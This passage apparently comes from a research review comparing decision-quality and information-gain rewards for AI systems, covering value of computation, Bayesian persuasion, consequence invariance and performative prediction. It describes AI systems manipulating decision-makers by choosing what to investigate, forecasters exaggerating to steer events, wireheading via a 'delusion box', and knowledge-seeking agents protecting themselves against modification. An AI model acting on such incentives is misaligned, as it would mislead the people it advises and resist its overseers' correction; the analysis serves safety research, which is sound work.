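The result does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the methods also differed in other ways. The network was trained beforehand on many simulated problems of the same kind, while the information-based methods fitted a new statistical model to each problem. The network also learned to plan several lookups ahead, while the information-based methods chose one at a time. The network did worse when Huang and colleagues trained it to consider only the next lookup. A cleaner test would train the same network once on decision utility and once on information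 gain.

The method based on information about the patient's outcome took about 26 minutes to choose each lookup, and the method based on information about the best treatment took nearly 10 minutes. The trained network took 0.015 seconds, although training a network takes around 10 hours on a graphics processor. Taking minutes per choice would rule out the two slower methods for choosing computations, because time spent choosing leaves less time for computing.

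The network's reward also shares a weakness with the realised drop in entropy, because it depends on the network's own predictions. If the network became overconfident about a treatment, it would record a false gain. Huang and colleagues reduced this risk by training the predictions on a logarithmic loss, which penalises overconfidence. They also scored the final choices against the treatment that was actually best, so false gains could not inflate the reported accuracy.

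Their other experiments are less useful for comparing the rewards. In one, the program had to predict a function's value at a given point, and its utility was the logarithmic score of the prediction, which makes the decision-quality reward an information reward. In others, the program had to find good settings for machine-learning software or good ways to synthesise a molecule, and none of the methods it was compared with used information gain.

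### Training on a loss or on information

Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026) report a better-controlled comparison in *ACTION-BED*. Their method trains two networks together, one that chooses the measurements and one that uses the results to make an estimate or decision. Both learn from the loss of that final estimate or decision.

The two main competing methods, DAD and ALINE, learn to choose measurements that maximise information gain. Rossa and colleagues trained each method this way, froze it, and then trained a second network to minimise the task's loss using the data the frozen method collected. Every method therefore had a final network trained for the task, and these final networks had matching designs.

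In the first task, the program takes 30 measurements of signal strength to locate two hidden sources. In the other two tasks, it applies forces to a single or double pendulum and estimates physical properties such as masses and lengths. The weighted error in the table counts errors in some properties more heavily than others. Lower is better, and each row has its own scale.

| Task and measure | Trained on this loss | DAD (information) | ALINE (information) | Random |
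|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sources, squared error | 0.55 | 5.6 | 0.21 | 22.4 |
| Single pendulum, squared error | 6.0 | 7.2 | 23.5 | 29.0 |
| Single pendulum, weighted error | 3.5 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 12.6 |
| Double pendulum, squared error | 1.11 | 2.10 | 11.2 | 20.0 |
| Double pendulum, weighted error | 1.51 | 2.46 | 14.0 | 48.0 |

Training on the loss gave the best result in four of the five rows. In the other, the hidden-source task, ALINE had less than half the error of the loss-trained method but needed about 2.5 times as much computing time. Rossa and colleagues suggest that ALINE did well there because it receives a reward after every measurement, while their method learns only from the final loss. On the pendulums, where planning ahead matters more, ALINE did much worse.

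These differences partly reflect how easy each reward is to learn from. Rossa and colleagues also trained a version of their method on a loss that gives extra credit for making small errors smaller. On the single pendulum, this version gained about 4.0 nats of information, compared with 3.8 to 3.9 for DAD, even though DAD was trained to maximise information. It also gained more than either rival method on the hidden sources. The programs trained to maximise information had therefore not found the most informative measurements, and some of their worse results in the table may come from incomplete training.

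The weighted error on the single pendulum gives clearer evidence of a conflict between the rewards. The program trained on it gained about 3.3 nats of information, less than DAD, but its weighted error was 20% lower. It had learned less overall but more about the properties that counted most in the weighted error. When Rossa and colleagues measured the ordinary squared error of both programs, using final networks trained on the weighted error, the specialised program had an error of 9.8, compared with 7.3 for DAD. On the double pendulum, however, the specialised program did better than DAD on both measures. The evidence that seeking information produces more widely useful data is therefore mixed.

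In a fourth task, the program sees five small patches of a handwritten digit and must identify it.

| Method | Reward for choosing patches | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|
| ACTION-BED | Logarithmic loss on the digit | 97.4% |
| iDAD | Information about the digit | 95.1% |
| DAD | Information about the whole image | 81.8% |
| Random | None | 71.4% |

Because the loss here is logarithmic, minimising it is the same as maximising information about the digit. The first two methods therefore have the same ideal choice of patches, and the gap between them comes from training. The much larger gap between iDAD and DAD is consistent with the target being important, since many details of an image don't help much to identify the digit. But iDAD and DAD also use different training procedures, so the target may not explain the whole gap.

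Rossa and colleagues also paired the measurement network from one version of their method with the final network from another. Performance fell substantially, so the value of the measurements depended on which final network used them. The final networks had learned to use the locations of the measurements as clues, along with the results, and these clues were misleading when a different network chose the locations.

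### When someone else makes the decision

A program that answers questions usually leaves the final decision to somebody else. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) scores data by the experimenter's expected loss when another person, an institution or a fixed program acts on it. The paper calls designs that minimise this loss "usage-aware".

One experiment compares decision quality and information gain on the same choice. A program makes 24 noisy measurements of 16 candidates, such as drug compounds, and then someone picks one candidate or keeps a default option worth zero. One rule tested, the knowledge gradient, picks the measurement with the highest myopic value for the final choice. Other rules maximised the expected information gain (EIG) or picked measurements at random.

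The knowledge gradient assumes that the person will pick the candidate with the highest estimated value if that estimate is above zero. Iqbal and Rainforth made the person increasingly cautious, requiring a candidate's estimate to be further above zero, relative to its uncertainty, before considering it. The knowledge gradient's loss rose with this caution, but maximising the EIG and measuring at random both did worse. Maximising the EIG probably did worse because, when beliefs about the candidates are independent and normally distributed, the information in a measurement depends on how uncertain the candidate's value is and not on how high its estimate is, so the program keeps measuring uncertain candidates even if nobody would choose them.

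A usage-aware version of the knowledge gradient did better than the original by predicting what the cautious person would choose. At the highest level of caution that Iqbal and Rainforth analysed in detail, it removed two-thirds of the extra loss caused by the person choosing differently than the experimenter would.

In their inspection task, a manufacturer tests a batch of products before a sceptical consumer decides whether to accept it. The batch has 16 zones, and the manufacturer can make up to 30 inspections, each of which destroys some products. The consumer thinks good batches are rarer than the manufacturer does, suspects four zones in particular, and accepts only if at least 80% sure that the batch is good. The manufacturer's loss counts wrong decisions and destroyed products.

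| Reward for choosing inspections | When inspections stop | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the consumer's decision | When that decision seems settled | 0.265 |
| Quality of the manufacturer's own decision | After all 30 | 0.414 |
| Information gain | After all 30 | 0.432 |
| None (random inspections) | After all 30 | 0.524 |
| Quality of the manufacturer's own decision | When that decision seems settled | 0.648 |

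The reward for the manufacturer's own decision did only slightly better than information gain when both used all 30 inspections. The difference of 0.018 is about the size of the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence that either reward is better.

The same decision-quality reward did worst when the program could stop early. The program trained on it stopped as soon as the manufacturer would have been satisfied, before the fifteenth inspection in 73% of cases, and the consumer then accepted fewer than 1% of the batches. The usage-aware program continued for longer and made 96% of its first five inspections in the four zones that the consumer suspected, compared with 15% for the program trained on the manufacturer's own decision.

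The clinical-trial experiment shows the same danger. A company plans a trial of a new therapy, and a regulator applies a fixed statistical test to the results. The best adaptive design that Iqbal and Rainforth trained was worth about €57.8 million on average. They also calculated the best single-stage design assuming the regulator would choose whatever looked best given the company's beliefs and aims. That design runs no trial, so it is worth nothing when the actual regulator requires test results.

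More information can even make a decision worse when the person deciding follows a fixed rule. Suppose the manufacturer and the consumer agree that a batch has an 80% chance of being good, and that accepting a bad batch or rejecting a good one has a loss of 1. The consumer's rule is to accept at 80% or 90% and reject at 70%. Without an inspection, the consumer accepts the batch and the expected loss is 0.2. An inspection would move the probability to either 70% or 90%, with equal chance. At 90%, the consumer accepts and the expected loss is 0.1. At 70%, the consumer rejects a batch that is probably good, and the expected loss is 0.7. The average is 0.4, twice the expected loss without the inspection.

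This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that the reasoner will take the action that looks best. For rules that depend only on the probabilities, Iqbal and Rainforth prove that more information never increases expected loss if and only if that loss is a concave function of the probabilities. The consumer's expected loss isn't concave, because it drops suddenly at 80%. When the expected loss isn't concave, no measure of uncertainty in DeGroot's sense can rank every set of possible experiments correctly, so just replacing entropy with another such measure can't fix an information reward.

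Another of their experiments used two image classifiers, trained and then frozen. One had learned mostly from clear views of the tops of handwritten digits, and the other from clear views of the bottoms. A program had to decide which parts of a new digit to measure precisely. Programs trained for the classifier that would use the measurements gave the most accurate results however much precise measurement was allowed, and their advantage was largest when little was allowed. A program that maximised information about the digit, as assessed using its own specially trained classifier, did worse. This fits the idea of usable information, because a detail that would let an ideal observer identify the digit may not help a particular classifier.

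### What remains untested

The experiments that compare the rewards directly all judge programs by their loss on a known decision or prediction, which favours a reward based on the same loss. A program that answers questions for the public has no such loss to train on. Iqbal and Rainforth come closest to this case in an experiment with two people who follow different rules and can choose from different sets of candidates. A program that weighted both people's decisions equally had a lower average loss than the better of two programs that each considered only one person's decisions. The advantage was greater when the two people had few candidates in common, but the program still required both rules to be known.

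The tasks are also small and mostly simulated, and they involve choosing data instead of computations. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) applies the theory of EIG to language models. For a language model, a computation could be a long line of reasoning, and predicting its result could be much harder than predicting a measurement on a pendulum.

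None of these experiments tests whether training on either reward gives a system preferences about the world. They measure regret, games won, errors and losses. The inspection task comes closest, because the usage-aware program learned to choose evidence for its effect on someone else's decision. The manufacturer's loss counted wrong decisions, so the program was trained to help the consumer decide correctly. But the method can use other losses. If the loss counted only rejected batches, the same training would favour inspections that led the consumer to accept a batch, whether or not it was good.

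## Does a decision-quality reward bring in preferences about the world?

None of the experiments on decision-quality rewards looked for preferences about the world, but there is a simple argument that such rewards create them:

1. Nobody can calculate the value of a computation (VOC) without a utility function.
2. A utility function ranks outcomes in the world.
3. That ranking steers any system that chooses its computations by VOC.
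4. Such a system therefore has a world-directed preference, meaning a preference for one state of the world over another that can guide what it does or outputs.

The claim about calculation is correct, because the definition of VOC includes a utility for each action in each state. The other claims are true of only some decision-quality rewards.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues use a similar idea in *The Scientist AI* to define goal-directedness, which they want their system to lack. They call an agent goal-directed if it favours one of two outcomes in the world that would otherwise be on an equal footing. A chess engine qualifies because it favours winning over losing. They add that holding a goal requires a choice between that goal and plausible alternatives, such as its negation.

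### Scores, stakes and outcomes

When the final decision in a VOC calculation is to report a probability, the utility function can score the report against the truth instead of ranking outcomes in the world. If the score is logarithmic, VOC equals expected information gain. A weather forecaster with this utility gets the same score for reporting a 90% chance of rain before a wet day as for reporting 10% before a dry one, so the utility doesn't include a preference for either kind of weather.

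Once she has reported a 90% chance of rain, she gains if it rains, because she then scores −0.152 bits rather than −3.322. If she had reported 10%, she would gain from a dry day instead. This matters only if she can affect the event, for example through a self-fulfilling prediction.

Many utility functions lie somewhere between a plain score and a ranking of outcomes, and they can have three distinct properties. One is the stakes weighting described earlier. For example, the designer of a smoke alarm may set the penalty for missing a fire at 50 times the penalty for a false alarm. But a correct alarm and a correct silence both have a penalty of zero, so the penalties include no preference for houses that don't burn.

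The second is a preference over outcomes, such as wanting the house not to burn. The third is an incentive to control, which exists when a system's reward depends on how the world turns out and the system's outputs can change that. A preference can exist without this incentive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. That person may still care a great deal about what happens.

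### A classifier with double weight on one class

Fornasiere and colleagues give an example that falls between these categories. They hold that a classifier trained with log likelihood (the logarithmic score) is not goal-directed, because its objective follows naturally from making observations. But they write that a classifier putting double the weight on one class "does have a preference".

Suppose the classifier reports a probability q that an image shows a tumour, and its loss counts double for images that do. If the true probability is p, its expected loss is

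−2p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 2p/(1 + p), where the reported odds are twice the correct odds. The classifier therefore does best by reporting 67% when the right figure is 50%, and 18% when it is 10%.

The double weight is a form of stakes weighting, but it makes honest reports suboptimal. The resulting reports match those of an honest classifier whose prior odds of a tumour were twice as high, so you can't tell from the reports alone whether the classifier has a preference or just a different prior. Anyone who knows about the weight can halve the reported odds and recover p.

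A designer can keep the double weight and still get honest reports by having the scoring program convert the classifier's report x to 2x/(1 + x) before applying the weighted loss. The best converted value is 2p/(1 + p), so the best report is p. The lowest expected loss at each p stays the same, so every computation keeps the same VOC, and the double weight affects the choice of computations in the same way whether or not the reports are honest.

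The weighted loss also shows some sign of a preference over outcomes. The weighted classifier's lowest expected loss is 0.39 nats when 90% of images show tumours and 0.52 nats when 10% do, so it would score better in a world with more tumours. With the ordinary logarithmic loss, which treats the two classes symmetrically, both figures would be 0.33 nats. The weighted classifier has an incentive to control outcomes only if it can affect how many people have tumours or which images it receives, and a classifier that labels a fixed set of images can't do either.

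The designer could also cancel this difference by adding a fixed penalty of 0.162 nats for every image that shows a tumour, whatever the classifier reports. The classifier would then do equally well in both worlds, and its best reports would stay the same because no report avoids the penalty. So the double weight is an example of stakes weighting, but the apparent preference for tumours depends on a term that doesn't affect the classifier's behaviour.

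### What the VOC keeps of a utility function

The same cancellation works for any utility function. Let U(a, s) be the utility of action a in state s, and add any function f(s) that depends on the state alone. With beliefs b, the value of the best action becomes

V′(b) = maxₐ E_b[U(a, s) + f(s)] = V(b) + E_b[f(s)]

because f(s) is the same for every action. After a computation that leads to new beliefs b′, the average value is

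E[V′(b′)] = E[V(b′)] + E( E_b′[f(s)] )

Under Bayes' rule, the possible new beliefs average out to the old ones. If the computation doesn't change the state, the last term is therefore E_b[f(s)] again. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes it:

VOC′ = E[V′(b′)] − V′(b) = E[V(b′)] − V(b) = VOC

The result also holds for the dynamic VOC, which looks ahead to later computations. When the reasoner stops, f(s) adds its expected value under the reasoner's beliefs at that point, and the average of that expected value does not depend on how many computations the reasoner has run.

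Tuisov uses a special case in a proof about regret, the difference between the utility of the best action in the actual state and the utility of the chosen action. Measuring regret instead of utility adds a term for the best action in each state, but this term cancels, so the VOC is the same for both measures.

Suppose the automated assistant in intensive care uses these utilities:

| | Respiratory failure | No respiratory failure |
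|---|---|---|
| Ventilate | 60 | 85 |
| Don't ventilate | 0 | 100 |

With these numbers, the assistant should recommend the ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure is above 20%. At 30%, it recommends ventilation and expects a utility of 77.5. A perfect diagnosis would raise this to 88, so its VOC is 10.5. If we add 1,000 to both numbers in the respiratory failure column, the table, taken literally, ranks any patient in respiratory failure far above any patient without it. But a perfect diagnosis would then raise the expected utility from 377.5 to 388, so its VOC is still 10.5.

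Subtracting the best number in each column leaves a loss of 60 for not ventilating a patient who needs it and a loss of 15 for ventilating one who doesn't. The VOC uses only these two losses, so it depends on how much the choice of action matters in each state, not on how good or bad the state is.

This removes only preferences about things the decision can't change. The loss of 60 still reflects how much worse it is to leave respiratory failure untreated than to treat it. But the same VOCs would result if the assistant only had to say whether the probability is above 20%, with penalties of 60 for wrongly saying "no" and 15 for wrongly saying "yes". An assistant that cares about the patient would therefore choose the same computations as one that only answers this question under these penalties.

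With only two actions, the choice of computations doesn't even depend on which outcomes are good. Imagine a poisoner whose utilities are the doctor's with the signs reversed. For any state,

−U(a₁, s) = U(a₂, s) − [U(a₁, s) + U(a₂, s)]

and the bracket depends only on the state. The poisoner's problem is therefore the doctor's problem with the two actions swapped and a function of the state added, so every computation has the same VOC for both. They would run the same computations, stop at the same point, and then do opposite things to the patient.

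This symmetry generally disappears with more than two actions. In the earlier example, A is worth 6 and B is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. A perfect simulation of B has a VOC of 2, whether a person wants the highest value or the lowest. Adding a third option that is certainly worth 10 reduces the VOC to 0 for a person who wants the highest value but leaves it at 2 for a person who wants the lowest.

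Fornasiere and colleagues require a choice between a goal and alternatives such as its negation. In a problem with two actions, choosing computations by VOC doesn't involve that choice. The doctor and the poisoner reveal their goals only in the final action.

### Where preferences about the state return

The cancellation depends on the computation not changing the state. Suppose the assistant can check for respiratory failure by calling a nurse, who also adjusts the patient's oxygen and so lowers the chance of failure from 30% to 20%. The extra 1,000 points for respiratory failure then lower the call's score by 100 points. An assistant using those utilities would have a reason to avoid the call because it makes the patient better, so its preference about the patient's condition would give it an incentive to control that condition.

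Tuisov's framework excludes such cases, along with any procedure in which the reasoner's actions change the world while it is still deliberating. The result therefore applies to a system that deliberates and then makes one decision. A system that thinks, acts and thinks again can use an early action to change the state in which it makes later decisions.

The cancellation also requires beliefs that average out correctly. A neural network may not meet this condition, so it matters how its developers calculate the reward. They might reward a computation for the rise in the network's own expected utility, as Huang and colleagues did in their treatment experiment. Suppose a faulty computation lowers the assistant's probability of respiratory failure from 30% to 10%. Its expected utility rises from 77.5 to 90, so it gets a reward of 12.5 for unjustified optimism. With the extra 1,000 points for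 respiratory failure, the same change would lower its expected utility from 377.5 to 190, and the reward would encourage it to overestimate the risk instead.

Developers can avoid this by scoring the decisions against the true state. If a is the best-looking action before the computation and a′ the best-looking action after it, the reward is

U(a′, s) − U(a, s)

Here f(s) cancels in every case, however badly the network updates its beliefs. The faulty computation makes the assistant withdraw its recommendation to ventilate, which loses 60 points if the patient is in respiratory failure and gains 15 if she isn't. If the original 30% estimate was correct, the average reward is −7.5, so training would discourage the computation.

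### Choosing computations by someone else's utility

So far, the same utility function has determined both which computations to run and which action to take. When a system advises someone else, the utility function that determines its computations can differ from the one that determines the action. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied this situation in 2011 under the name "Bayesian persuasion", using the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

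In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach correct verdicts, so he convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, but he must report the result truthfully, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor's best investigation gives an incriminating result for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The chance of an incriminating result is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of these results come from guilty defendants, so an incriminating result raises the judge's probability of guilt to exactly 50%, and he convicts. Any other result proves innocence. The investigation therefore raises the conviction rate from 0 to 60%.

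The table compares this investigation with two others, a strict one that incriminates half of the guilty defendants and no innocent ones, and a complete one that always reveals whether the defendant is guilty.

| Investigation | Convictions | Correct verdicts | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% | 0 |
| Prosecutor's choice | 60% | 70% | 0.281 bits |
| Strict | 15% | 85% | 0.310 bits |
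| Complete | 30% | 100% | 0.881 bits |

The probabilities the judge uses are all calibrated. Half of the defendants with a 50% probability of guilt are guilty, and none of those with a probability of zero are. Checking the reports against the facts would therefore reveal nothing wrong. The prosecutor influences the verdicts only by choosing what to find out.

Calibration does limit how often he can get a conviction. The average probability of guilt must stay at 30%, and the judge convicts only at 50% or more, so no truthful investigation can lead to convictions in more than 0.3/0.5 = 60% of cases. If the judge required a probability of 90%, the limit would be one third.

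The same thing could happen in intensive care if the hospital earned money for each ventilated patient and chose the assistant's computations to increase its income. Suppose 10% of the patients are in respiratory failure and doctors ventilate only when the reported probability of failure is above 20%. Without further computation, they would ventilate nobody. If the hospital chose a simulation that led to the most ventilation, doctors would ventilate almost half the patients even if the assistant reported honestly, and about four in five of those patients would not need it.

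Adding a term that depends only on guilt to the prosecutor's utility would not change which investigation he chooses, since no investigation changes who is guilty. His preference for convictions depends on the verdict, which information can change, so it does affect his choice. If he also decided the verdict, he would convict everyone, and every investigation would have a VOC of zero for him. The choice of computations steers the verdict here because the prosecutor chooses the investigation using his utility, while the judge chooses the verdict using the judge's own.

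Choosing investigations by the judge's own utility can't harm the judge on average, apart from their cost, because VOC is never negative for the decision-maker. The judge would choose the complete investigation, or the strict one if that were the only alternative to the prosecutor's.

The judge is no worse off with the prosecutor's investigation than with none, since 70% of verdicts are correct either way. But he loses the benefit of a better investigation, and he now convicts 30 innocent people per 100 defendants, up from none. The protection depends on the judge knowing how the prosecutor chose the investigation. If he mistook it for the strict one, he would treat every incriminating result as proof of guilt and be wrong about half of them.

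### When steering amounts to having a preference

The last step of the original argument infers what a system prefers from what its reward steers it towards. Suppose a developer trains a network to choose investigations and rewards it for convictions. Even if the network doesn't represent convictions as a goal, it has a world-directed preference in the sense used here, because its choices systematically lead to convictions instead of acquittals.

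By contrast, a network trained on correct verdicts chooses the same investigations as a network whose only task is to say whether each defendant is guilty, with equal penalties for the two kinds of error. Its choices therefore give no reason to think it has a preference about what happens to defendants, beyond a preference for correct answers.

Bengio and colleagues suggest recognising intention from behaviour by looking for a system that reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. In the example, the prosecutor's best investigation leaves the probability of guilt at either zero or exactly the judge's threshold. If reports cluster just above a decision-maker's threshold in case after case, an auditor has some reason to suspect that someone is choosing computations to influence the decision. The evidence would not be conclusive, because the available computations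 might produce such a pattern even if nobody chose them to influence the decision.

### Consequence invariance

Consequence invariance requires that training never reward a predictor for the downstream effects of its predictions. Fornasiere and colleagues describe this as cutting off any training signal about those effects. Without that signal, a predictor can't learn to bias its answers towards the outcomes somebody prefers.

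Bengio and colleagues give an informal and a formal version. In the informal one, the training objective, the rule for updating the network, and the choice among saved versions of it may not reward or select a predictor because of the "realized, predicted, or desired" consequences of deploying its answers. The predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences, such as what would happen if a hospital published a certain forecast.

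The formal version uses reshufflings of the future, which exchange possible worlds while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. For example, a reshuffling might swap heads and tails for a fair coin that has not been tossed. A training objective is consequence-invariant if it gives every predictor the same score as its reshuffled counterpart. An objective that rewarded a predictor for making heads more likely would not be consequence-invariant, because it would give a lower score to one that made tails more likely by the same amount.

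In one of their examples, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast influences each step. A consequence-invariant predictor can't push the marker from both sides towards a chosen point on the right, because the invariance requires the opposite push in the mirror-image position. But it could push the marker towards the centre, which is its own mirror image. The formal condition therefore rules out many kinds of steering, but not all.

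Decision-quality rewards get different verdicts under these definitions, depending on where the utilities and outcomes come from.

**VOC with outcome utilities.** Training violates the informal requirement if it rewards a computation because a real decision then turns out better, whether the developer observes the outcome or predicts it with a model. Bengio and colleagues rule out rewarding any downstream outcome, including harmless ones, so a reward for healthy patients fails just as a reward for convictions does. The cancellation of f(s) doesn't change this, since the reward still depends on the decision's outcome.

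**VOC in simulated decisions.** Suppose the developer writes a set of imaginary decisions in advance, each with a fixed table of losses. The network answers questions from old records, and its reward is the improvement in the imaginary decision, which the developer checks against the recorded truth. Nobody acts on the answers, so there are no realised consequences, and computing the reward doesn't require predicting what deployment would cause. The most natural reading is that this reward meets the informal requirement.

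The conclusion changes if the simulation includes a doctor who reads the answer and a patient who then recovers or dies, because the reward then depends on the predicted effects of giving the answer. Fornasiere and colleagues explicitly exclude objectives that optimise anticipated future performance, as in model-based planning. They want the training signal to depend only on how accurate the prediction is for the question at hand. Under that stricter requirement, it is doubtful whether even a fixed table of losses is allowed if it scores decisions instead of probabilities.

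A value-of-computation reward meets the informal requirement if it uses a proper score to measure improvement in a probability report against fixed records. It also fits Bengio and colleagues' recommendation for software that learns which tools to call, such as databases or simulations, which is to define success as improving the training objective rather than achieving effects in the world. But a proper score doesn't guarantee compliance. If developers deploy several versions of a predictor and keep the one with the lowest error on later events, they have selected it partly for how its answers affected those events, which Bengio and colleagues also forbid.

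### Where the definition leaves the verdict unclear

Stakes weighting is the hardest case. If heads gets double weight for the untossed coin, the best report is a 67% chance of heads, with an expected loss of 0.95 nats. The reshuffled predictor reports 33% and has an expected loss of 1.30 nats. Because these scores differ, the objective violates the formal condition, even though the training involves no effects of deploying either report. The corrected score that makes honest reports optimal also fails, because it still penalises errors in one direction more than equal errors in the other.

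If the weight applies to something already settled, such as whether an old image shows a tumour, no reshuffling can change the answer, so the formal definition does not cover the weight. The same classifier could thus violate the condition when it predicts next year's tumours but not when it labels last year's images.

Bengio and colleagues' design has a version of this problem. They want training to give questions about safety a minimum weight and to keep the weights the same under every reshuffling. A designer can do both only by giving each reshuffled counterpart of a safety question the same weight as the question itself, including counterparts that nobody has a practical reason to ask.

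The formal condition also depends on the prior. Two futures count as interchangeable only if the prior is symmetric between them, so an asymmetric prior leaves fewer symmetries to enforce. Bengio and colleagues argue that a reward for preferred outcomes violates both versions of the requirement, but they leave exactly how the two versions relate to future work. They also say the formal condition is hard to certify from a system's behaviour, so in practice a developer would have to build it into the training objective.

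It is also unclear whether the requirement applies to a component that only chooses computations. Fornasiere and colleagues require strict neutrality from the part of their system that estimates probabilities, but allow the part that generates ideas more freedom. On that view, a decision-quality reward might be acceptable for choosing what to think about. But Bengio and colleagues count an answer averaged over several lines of reasoning as the predictor's own output, and whatever chooses those lines of reasoning affects the answer. That effect can be large, as with the prosecutor, who determines most of the verdicts without ever misreporting a probability.

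## Does an information or accuracy reward avoid preferences about the world?

An information or accuracy reward depends only on beliefs and the truth, so it seems to create no preference about how the world turns out. The logarithmic score, for example, gave the weather forecaster no preference between wet and dry days, and adding up such scores over many questions doesn't create a preference either.

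This argument assumes that the forecaster can't affect the weather. If a system can influence what it observes, which questions it receives or what people do with its answers, it can raise its score by changing the world as well as by learning more about it.

### Agents built to seek knowledge

Knowledge-seeking agents act only to gain information. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced them as an alternative to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and plans its actions to maximise reward. Orseau's agent doesn't need the "teacher" that defines AIXI's rewards, because its goal is to explore its world completely.

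*AIXIjs* (2017) describes how these agents work. The agent has a set of hypotheses about its environment, each of which predicts what it will observe after any sequence of actions. It gives each hypothesis a probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. A utility function assigns a number to the history so far, and the agent plans the actions with the highest expected total utility, usually giving less weight to the distant future. An ordinary reinforcement learner is the special case where the number is the reward it has just received. A knowledge-seeker can use the fall in its own uncertainty instead:

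u = H[beliefs before the observation] − H[beliefs after it]

The expected value of u is the expected information gain (EIG) about which hypothesis is true.

Orseau's first agents used a different utility, based on how improbable each observation was. One version gets log₂ 1/p for an observation with probability p, so it seeks observations with high entropy. This works well in a deterministic world, where an observation is unpredictable only if the agent has something to learn from it. But suppose a room contains an untuned television that shows one of 1,024 equally likely patterns every second, and a closed box holding a ball that is equally likely to be red or blue. The agent gets 10 bits each time it looks at the television, but only 1 bit, once, for opening the box. It therefore watches the television forever, which *AIXIjs* calls getting "hooked on noise".

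Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solved this problem by rewarding information about the environment itself. If all the agent's hypotheses agree that the television is random, watching it gives no reward, so the agent opens the box. They show that this agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids traps it could not escape. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls the two kinds of agent "entropy-seeking" and "information-seeking".

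An information-seeking agent has no conventional goal. It has no preference about whether a ball in a box is red or blue, but it prefers a world where it can open the box to one where somebody has locked it. This makes it goal-directed in Fornasiere and colleagues' sense and gives it a reason to break the lock. It has no reason to avoid harming others unless the harm would reduce what it can learn. If the quickest way to find out how much weight a bridge can bear is to load it until it collapses, the agent has a reason to do that.

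A knowledge-seeking agent also has a reason to protect itself. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau consider agents whose code the environment can rewrite. They argue that a knowledge-seeking agent must prevent such changes to keep choosing its actions intelligently, although survival is not its only aim. Their arguments are mostly informal and concern idealised agents that no real computer could run.

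A reward for information doesn't create these reasons on its own. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes passive learning, where the learner doesn't interact with its data source, from acting in an environment. A passive learner can reduce the same entropy only by processing its data better. Fornasiere and colleagues intend their system to be passive in this sense. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system should average over them instead of seeking an experiment to decide between them.

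### Predictable worlds and uncertain ones

Rewarding accuracy and rewarding information can lead to opposite behavior. Ring and Orseau compare a knowledge-seeker with a prediction-seeker, which earns a reward of 1 for each input it predicts correctly. Both agents have a "delusion box" that lets them rewrite their own inputs. The prediction-seeker programs the box to produce a predictable sequence, which blocks out the real world. The knowledge-seeker doesn't keep using the box, because it can't learn anything from a sequence it wrote itself.

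In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau says that an agent whose only goal was to predict well might jump into a trap where every observation was the same, because its predictions would then be perfect. A knowledge-seeking agent would assign the trap no value.

If a reasoner reports its beliefs honestly and those beliefs are right on average, its average logarithmic score is the negative of its remaining entropy. Rewarding accuracy therefore favours a world with little entropy. Information gain can't exceed the entropy the reasoner starts with, so rewarding it favours a world with plenty of uncertainty that computing can resolve.

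Suppose a program predicts each morning whether a road will be jammed, and the council also asks it whether to keep the road open. If the road is open, the program's estimate of the chance of a jam starts at 50%, and running a simulation moves it to 90% or 10%. If the road is closed, there are no jams.

| Average for each morning | Road open | Road closed |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score of the final report | −0.469 bits | 0 |
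| Information gain | 0.531 bits | 0 |

Over 1,000 mornings, a program rewarded for its score would gain 469 bits by persuading the council to close the road. A program rewarded for information would lose 531 bits if the road closed, so it has an incentive to argue for keeping it open. These incentives arise even though neither reward is defined in terms of traffic.

Some accuracy rewards favor the same outcomes as information gain. If the program is rewarded for how much its score improves during each morning's computing, the reward averages 0.531 bits when the road is open and zero when it is closed. Designers therefore need to know whether a reward measures the level of accuracy, which gives a system a reason to avoid hard questions, or the change in accuracy, which gives it a reason to make sure it keeps getting them.

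### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A program that only publishes forecasts can still change the world if people act on them. Machine-learning researchers call this *performative prediction*. For a yes/no event, let q be the published probability and p the actual chance of the event. The expected squared error is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. If the forecast can't affect the event, the forecaster can reduce only the first term, so an honest forecast scores best. If p depends on q, the forecaster can also reduce the second term by making the event more predictable.

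For example, suppose a candidate's chance of winning an election is 47.5% plus a quarter of whatever probability the forecaster publishes. A forecast of 63.3% would be correct, because the chance would then be 63.3%, and its expected squared error would be 0.2322. If the forecaster publishes 70% instead, the chance rises to only 65%, but the expected squared error falls to 0.2300. The exaggeration makes the forecast wrong by five percentage points, but it makes the election more predictable, which reduces the expected error by more than the inaccuracy adds. A forecaster trying to minimize this error would therefore exaggerate.

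*Performative Prediction* (2020) uses a similar example with a biased coin to distinguish two standards for predictors. A *performatively stable* predictor is the best one for the data that results from its own use. A *performatively optimal* predictor has the lowest error of all predictors when each is scored on the data that results from its own use. In the election example, 63.3% is stable and 70% is optimal.

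Whether the election forecaster learns to exaggerate depends on how developers train it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes developers repeatedly fitting a model, deploying it and getting data that the deployment has changed. If the forecaster starts at 50% and developers refit it to the results each time, its forecast moves to 60%, then 62.5%, and eventually 63.3%. But if they deploy many forecasters and keep the one with the lowest error, they will select the one that exaggerates.

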